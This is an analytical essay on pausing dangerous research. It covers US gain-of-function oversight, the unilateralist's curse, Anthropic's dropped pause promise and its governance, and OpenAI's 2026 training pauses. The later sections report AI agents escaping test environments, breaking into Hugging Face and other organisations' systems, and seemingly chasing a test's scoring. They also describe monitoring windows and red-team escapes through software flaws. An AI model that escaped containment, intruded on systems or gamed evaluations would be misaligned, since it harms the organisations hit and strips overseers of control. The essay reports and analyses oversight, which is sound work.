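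In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause, regardless of who funded it. The pause affected 18 projects, and officials soon exempted seven of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic germ.

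A proposal reached the review committee only if the funding agency, usually NIH, decided that it qualified. The committee examined three projects in roughly its first four years. In 2018 it approved new flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka, which the public learned from a report in *Science* the following February. So few referrals could mean that hardly anyone was proposing dangerous work, or that NIH, which wanted to fund good virology, was defining "dangerous" narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which, because the agency did not publish the proposals it did not refer.

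A new policy in May 2024 widened the checks. It was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to a *Science* report reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Universities had prepared for the rules to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them.

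### From a pause to a ban

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. On 18 June, NIH gave institutions until 30 June to search their projects for such research (Elliott, 2025). Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Several other experts found its wording so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

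The new policy was due in early September 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026. It replaced lists of dangerous agents with seven results an experiment might produce, such as making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that aims at one of these results, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious.

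The scientist first judges whether the work qualifies and must put that judgement in writing. If the work might qualify, the scientist's institution assesses it and a single independent federal board reviews it, normally within 90 days. The board makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Under the U.S. Government policy, the board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that the rules do not apply to them. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

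In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on such research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the 2011 experiments, welcomed it and, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), read it as forbidding work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But under a footnote, officials are to weigh the possible harm against the value of new medical treatments, a benefit that supporters claimed for the 2011 studies. The footnote gives no method for doing this.

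This may be why Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The definition of "potential" adds to the uncertainty. It leaves out results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, which keeps ordinary projects out of the review. But even a small chance of a pandemic may deserve a review, as Kent argued about the colliders.

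Other scientists think the policy goes too far. In an article reproduced by Huxiu, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safer facilities and training instead.

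Funding agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance by mid-November. Late that month, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for it in *Immediate*, a list of rule changes. Projects that NIH had flagged in 2025 were to stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. They had been suspended for about a year and a half, and the scientists still did not know what they would have to show to resume.

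### Work that federal money does not reach

These rules depend on the threat to withhold funding. That threat is powerful in American virology, where NIH pays for much of the work, and it extends to foreign laboratories that rely on American grants, including Fouchier's. It is weak against a company or a rich donor who doesn't want a grant. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that cryptocurrency billionaires had put money into pandemic prevention research.

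The federal government has tried to use its funding to influence research it does not pay for. Under the 2024 policy, an institution that took any federal money for life sciences was supposed to apply similar oversight to its privately funded scientists. The 2026 policy requires such institutions to look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. It only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent checks. It warns that failing to do so might affect their chances of federal funding later, but a company that never plans to apply can ignore that.

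Trump's order had also called for a strategy on privately funded research by the start of November 2025, with a proposal for any new law needed. The July 2026 policy still provided only for a working group to explore the options. Experts writing about the 2024 rules had already asked Congress to apply them to research regardless of who funds it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

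The leading bill in Congress would strengthen control over federal grants but would not cover privately funded research. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes March 2025 proposals for an independent board that would have to approve federal funding for high-risk studies. One of these became the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senator Rand Paul reported to the full Senate that September. The president would appoint the board's eight members and the Senate would confirm them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. This board could refuse funding, whereas the board in the 2026 policy can only advise the agency that wants to provide it.

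Federal rules on "select agents" apply to privately funded laboratories too, requiring any that hold certain dangerous germs or toxins to register. But those rules are based mostly on a list of known agents, so they are poorly suited to controlling experiments that make a harmless germ dangerous.

A 2022 dispute shows how much can depend on establishing who paid for an experiment. Researchers at Boston University combined parts of the original COVID-19 strain and a newer variant. The resulting virus killed eight of ten mice, compared with all six exposed to the original strain and none exposed to the newer variant. Critics said the experiment should have gone through the federal review. The researchers denied that it was gain-of-function work, and NIH denied having paid for it, although the researchers' paper acknowledged NIH grants. Boston's public health commission had approved the work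 under local rules that applied regardless of grant funding, much as Cambridge had done with recombinant DNA.

NIH is now rewriting the guidelines that followed Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from altered DNA to all biological hazards. The draft would apply to institutions that receive NIH money.

### When any one of several laboratories can go ahead

Even if every laboratory cared only about the public good, leaving each to decide for itself would make a harmful experiment more likely. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it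 soon becomes widely known.

When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Each scientist has estimated whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate is a little wrong. The scientist most likely to publish is the one who most overestimates the net benefit. Adding more scientists makes it more likely that someone's estimate will be badly wrong, even if no one is reckless.

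Suppose five laboratories could each do an experiment that would in fact cause more harm than good. Each judges it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed. The chance that a given laboratory holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

With ten laboratories the risk would be 65%, and with 20 it would be 88%. For five laboratories to bring the risk back down to 10%, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%.

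The same arithmetic applies to funders. If a laboratory can turn to any of five independent funders, the most optimistic one decides whether the experiment happens. It helps if a government stops paying, especially if it is by far the largest funder, but four remaining funders with the same 10% error rate would still leave a 34% chance that at least one of them pays.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would give weight to what the others have decided. They could talk first, vote, let one body decide, or become more reluctant to act alone. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem. The winner is usually the person who overestimated the prize the most, so a sensible bidder offers less than the prize seems to be worth.

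The others' silence can be strong evidence against an experiment. If harmful and useful experiments are equally common, and each laboratory judges either kind correctly 90% of the time, a laboratory that favours an experiment after four others have independently rejected it should put the odds that it is useful at only 1 to 729. But a laboratory often doesn't know whether the others rejected the idea or never thought of it.

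### How far the model applies

The 41% figure depends on the five laboratories making their mistakes independently. But virologists read the same journals, train in the same places and may rely on the same flawed safety report. If all five laboratories followed one report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful experiment would stay at 10%. If half of each laboratory's 10% chance of error came from a mistake they all make together, the chance that at least one proceeds would be about 28%.

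Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. With independent judgements, requiring three of the five to agree would cut the chance of a harmful experiment from 41% to under 1%. If half of the error is shared, the chance under the same rule is about 5%, because the majority shares the mistake. The advisory board's 12–6 split over Fouchier's paper suggests that experts on this subject don't all think alike, but it doesn't show how independent their judgements are.

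Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that the actors want the same outcome and differ only in their estimates. But a scientist who will become famous for being first, or an AI company that fears a rival, may go ahead for reasons other than a mistaken estimate. Asking such an actor to respect the group's judgement may achieve little without a penalty. Disagreement over flu research is also partly about values, such as how much risk to strangers a vaccine is worth, and those questions may have no correct answer for the group to find.

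Holding back can also be a mistake. In the table, the same five independent laboratories each judge both harmful and useful experiments correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | A harmful experiment goes ahead | Nobody does a useful experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the problem, since the most pessimistic laboratory then decides for all. That may be the better error for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because scientists can do the experiment later but can't recall a virus that has spread. But this argument only supports vetoes on experiments of that kind. According to Huxiu, about half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Others were antibody studies with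 no direct connection to a dangerous germ.

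## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

In the flu example, one laboratory undid the restraint of the other four by going ahead. A company that expects a rival to go ahead may therefore see little point in holding back. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause anyway if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly because it feared that rivals would continue while it paused.

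### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the precautions each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the precautions in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

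Arthur Compton's limit for the atomic bomb became public only in an interview 14 years after the test. Anthropic published its conditions for starting and ending a pause in advance, so outsiders could read them. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a level, and it could rewrite the levels.

Anthropic changed the policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter precautions. In May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what its current security standard had to prevent. Anthropic also tightened the policy during this period by adding a threshold for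 models that could speed up AI research.

### What the policy has required since February 2026

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it dropped the commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

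The company revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the full reasoning for dropping the promise. The old policy had required acceptable risk from Anthropic's models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise in advance.

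The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's own plans include better security research, closer monitoring and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendation alone. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

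An appendix still includes a duty to delay, which depends on competitors. In the appendix, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which came into dispute because of METR's twofold figure.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
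| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case Anthropic gives as its reason for the change, so the policy requires no delay there. A duty that applies only when Anthropic is well ahead may seldom matter either, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy does not define a "significant" lead. And if even one competitor lacks strong precautions, Anthropic no longer has a duty to match those that have them.

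In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. The current text says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which does not commit it either way.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic says in its defence that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. It is probably fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it, because there is no public evidence that a pause was due in February. The distinction doesn't help anyone who had relied on the promise. The promise was valuable because it would apply even when a pause was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it when that situation began to look likely.

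### What Anthropic held back without the promise

Anthropic has nevertheless paused or delayed parts of its work several times since then. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations, which test a model's hacking abilities. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* notes that since July, OpenAI, Google and Meta have also reported models taking unplanned or forbidden actions during tests.

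Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the autumn training delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it required before training its next generation of models and needed time to meet them. Dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. The company also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and began replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

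Anthropic itself decided on every measure in the table.

| What it held back | What prompted the decision | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber evaluations, summer 2026 | Apparently the break-ins during tests | Anthropic's decision to resume |
| Higher-risk training environments, summer 2026 | Apparently the same break-ins | It ended after several weeks |
| Pretraining of the next model, from November | Higher standards for security and alignment | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
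| Full internal deployment of one frontier model, autumn | Amodei's wish to start following his own proposals for legislation | Anthropic's decision, after further testing |
| General release of new frontier models, autumn | The same proposals | No date or condition in The Straits Times' report |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" this close, and the delay is some evidence that Anthropic still cared about safety after it dropped the promise. But under the old policy, an outsider could have compared Anthropic's safeguards with the level its models had reached. Anthropic now decides when it is satisfied enough to end the training delay, and outsiders have no published standard for checking that decision.

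### Who inside Anthropic could overrule Amodei

The responsible scaling officer, an Anthropic employee, carries out the policy and approves decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. Since both must approve, the officer could presumably block a decision. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal.

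The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report after others at Anthropic have approved it. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, both must explicitly approve the report. The trust can also demand an outside review of a report, and the reviewer cannot be chosen without its consent. The board can change all of these rules, however, because it approves amendments to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

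The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Under the original plan, a special class of shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Shortly before the flotation, the trustees could elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of those four seats was empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei could break a tie.

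The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the board, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, explains that Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on the committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

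If a simple majority is enough to dismiss the chief executive, the trust's three directors would need one more vote. The director most likely to join them is one the founders' committee had accepted. This is a check on Amodei, but a weaker one than "the trust elects a majority" suggests.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. Since Anthropic went public, the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which matters if its job is to recognise when a training run is too dangerous.

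Ordinary shareholders gained little say when the shares began trading on 19 November, because the founders can outvote them with a special share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them could outvote Amodei and choose different directors for the seats that shareholders fill. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a process begins that ends with the company taking back the special share.

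Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which protects its directors if they decide to pause. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, NDTV Profit reports. An investor who sued over a pause would therefore have a weak case. But the directors have wide discretion and could just as easily use it to approve the next model.

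### Whether a careful company should carry on

Anthropic's case for building frontier models can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Other companies will build very capable AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.
3. A careful company that stops alone loses that influence.
4. So stopping alone would increase the risk, and Anthropic should continue.

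Rivals' conduct mostly supports the claim that others will build the technology anyway. Google released four frontier models in the six weeks or so before Anthropic announced its delay. In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. He also noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta evidently will hold a model back for its own reasons, but it is much more doubtful that rivals would stop because Anthropic had.

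The argument that someone will build the most dangerous models anyway also ignores timing. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference to safety, so Anthropic's withdrawal could still be worthwhile if it delayed those models by even a few months. And every company can make the same prediction about the others. If Anthropic, Google and Meta all continue because each expects the others to, their predictions come true only because they all act on them.

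The claim that a careful company lowers the total risk depends on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, attracts talented people by behaving responsibly, and so pushes competitors to match it. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Some evidence suggests that setting an example works. According to GovAI, safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Amodei relies mainly on his experience with recruits, and he thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy.

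He also admits the strategy's main drawback, which is that it works better if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured either effect. If Anthropic's example cut the industry's risk by a tenth and the extra competition raised it by a tenth, the risk would fall by about 1% overall. The prospectus gives some reason to worry about the competition. Mowshowitz reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

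If other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy the withdrawal of its strictest promise. Mowshowitz asked in February, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" OpenAI's safety framework already makes allowance for what rivals do.

Whether a company loses its influence by stopping depends on how long it stops. After a permanent halt, Anthropic's models would be out of date within a year or so, and it would have little to teach anyone about the newest systems. During a pause of a few months, it would still have models near the frontier for its staff to study. It could also pay for the pause, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but its commitment to buy roughly $800 billion of computing would make a long halt very costly. The argument that stopping would end Anthropic's influence is strongest against a permanent halt, which Anthropic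 never promised. Its 2023 promise was to pause until the safeguards caught up. In November, the company judged that it could sustain a slowdown on its own for at least six weeks.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument sets no upper limit on the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% without Anthropic and 19% with it, Anthropic should continue, and the same reasoning would apply at 90% and 89%. The old policy did set a limit, though a vague one, by referring to acceptable levels of risk. The current policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous, and to explain why the benefits justify that risk, but it sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

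### "We would stop"

The closest thing to a limit is Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it decided it could not build AI safely. As Mowshowitz objected, the promise doesn't include a test for whether it can.

Bad results alone are unlikely to change Anthropic's mind. Each time a model misbehaves, its developers can conclude that they need better methods or more time, and they will often be right. Someone has to decide when repeated failure means the task is impossible, or at least impossible in the time available. At Anthropic, that decision would fall first to the chief executive and an officer who works for the company.

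The people deciding would also lose a great deal of money. Financial Express reports that the prospectus lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, a figure that may include stock options. At the price on the morning he published his essay, they were worth roughly $24 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that he and the other founders have pledged to give away 80%. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest, but he still has billions of dollars and his life's work at stake.

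A usable test would name an observation in advance and let someone outside the company judge whether it had occurred. Anthropic could promise, for example, to stop training larger models if outside assessors found that a model had hidden dangerous behaviour from its safety tests and the company had not fixed the problem within six months. Anthropic would probably object that nobody can yet write a good test of this kind. It gave a similar reason for abandoning fixed lists of precautions, which it had found "overly rigid". That is a fair objection to any particular test, but the company could allow changes that the assessors agree to. Without a test, outsiders can't tell a company that has good reason to think safety is possible from one that will never conclude otherwise.

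### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Anthropic's fear of pausing alone can be reasonable even if its rivals share its worries. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to slow down or race. The points in the table are invented. They show how good each company's leaders consider each outcome, counting both profit and the risk of catastrophe.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
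| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies would most like both to slow down, which would give them 4 points each. But if A expects B to race, A would get 0 points for slowing down and 2 for racing, so it races. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 points each.

A doesn't have to be certain that B will slow down. If the chance of that is p, slowing is worth 4p points to A on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Slowing is better when

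4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3.

So A will slow down if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Having more competitors makes A less likely to slow down. Suppose A has four rivals, and any one of them can spoil the outcome by racing. If each is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under two-thirds, so A races even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

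If each company can verify what the other is doing, A can see when B has slowed down. A then gets 4 points for slowing and only 3 for racing, so it slows too, and B can reason the same way. Neither company has to become less selfish, and no regulator has to punish anyone, because the companies lacked only reliable information about each other.

Verification is less effective when the reward for racing alone is larger. If the 3 becomes a 5, each company would most like to race while the other holds back. A single inspection then achieves little, because A could start racing the next day. Continuous checks still work if they are quick. If B can discover within days that A is racing and start racing itself, A is effectively choosing between 4 points for both holding back and 2 for both racing. If discovery takes a year, A may already have a lead that B can't close. A large enough penalty would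 also remove the temptation. Racing alone gains A one extra point, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2 points.

Anthropic's commitment to match competitors that have strong precautions is conditional in this way. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds, and OpenAI's leaders complain that they lack the same information about their rivals. Anthropic now gives outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, nearly as much access as an employee has. Such evaluators could help if every company admitted them and they could tell competitors what they found.

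The November delay doesn't quite fit the example, since Anthropic slowed down without knowing that anyone else would. It probably did so because a six-week delay hurt it far less than the 0 in the table implies. A short delay can also show rivals that Anthropic means what it says, which might raise their estimate of p. To halt for longer, Anthropic would need much better evidence that the others were stopping too.

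## OpenAI's training pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026 and cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Like Anthropic, it held back without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. Bodies above its chief executive have the formal power to order at least some of these steps, but it is unclear whether any of them did.

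### Who can halt work at OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. OpenAI settled the terms of its restructuring in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have challenged it in court. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. Anthropic's directors have to balance profit against their company's mission.

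The agreements let the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board require "mitigation measures" at the company, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own rules would permit. They don't mention ending a training run or taking a model away from OpenAI's staff, so whether the committee could do either depends on how broadly one reads "mitigation measures".

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. When the agreements took effect, the two boards otherwise had almost the same members, including Altman, so foundation directors who overruled the company would mostly have been overruling a board they also sat on. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

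OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, sets the rules for most decisions. Models at the first of its two danger levels, "High", need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the second, "Critical", also need them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff evaluates models. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* says the group reports to the company's leaders and the board committee. The chief executive, or someone he names, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The committee's role may be small in practice, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

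In 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to relax the framework's requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026). Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", but this leaves out the conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

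These conditions require OpenAI to stay more careful than its least careful rival, but they let it weaken its safeguards nearly to that rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival released an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be the more protective of the two. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had changed. Anthropic's current policy likewise requires less of Anthropic when a close rival is careless.

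### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors have once used their greatest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board, which then controlled the company directly, removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company staying intact. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

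A law firm's review confirmed the following March that the directors had acted within their legal powers. They lost because they could not run the company without its staff, who had somewhere else to go. The review also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so the episode doesn't show how employees would react if a board halted a dangerous training run. Employees would probably accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive. But a long halt would threaten their shares and their work much as the dismissal did, and the 2025 agreements can't stop them from leaving.

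### What OpenAI halted and when it resumed

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face systems. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, though METR's outside investigation found they seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Separately, OpenAI was finding that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, was unusually good at hacking. The break-in and the findings about Astra prompted the August decisions.

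The table combines OpenAI's announcements with accounts in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), Fiegerman's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (2026), and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| When | Trigger | What OpenAI halted | Condition for resuming | What happened next |
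|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face breach | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | A more secure way to run code, then a review of each piece of work | OpenAI allowed the work to resume piece by piece |
| 7 August | Signs that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Moving the work to upgraded environments | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
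| August, announced on the 18th | The breach and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | The pause lasted two weeks |
| August, announced on the 18th | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | OpenAI started it on 28 August |
| 20 September | A research model got onto the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
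| Late September | Poor results in GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment tests | Release of that model | None; OpenAI cancelled the release | A successor came out on 17 November |

OpenAI presented each of these as its own decision. Altman announced the August pause in a post on X, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped "the pace of safety and alignment". These announcements don't make clear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the halts, approved them or only heard about them. The same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk now reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

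The conditions for resuming mostly described work to be done. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting its largest run, but the phrase includes no score or test that an outsider could check. Ten days after announcing the hold, the company decided it had enough evidence. A model reached the internet again 23 days later, in September. This escape suggests that OpenAI had overestimated its improved security. It does not prove that the August restart was a mistake, because OpenAI contained the escape and the run that had been on hold may not have been involved.

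Under a much more specific rule from August, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system finding a possible serious violation. The responsible teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved it is dangerous. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as the one OpenAI calls Sol. Its weakness is that an agent could work for up to an hour before anyone had to stop it. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

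During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported finding no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors detecting them. The repairs justified restarting better than a general statement of confidence would have, but OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to approve them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that two outside groups had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

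Live internet access has not returned. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it considers training frontier models without it to be the responsible approach.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model with safeguards that restricted its hacking abilities. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that within days the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote an essay warning that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki helped run this work and, unlike the employees who have resigned in protest, was in a position to slow it down.

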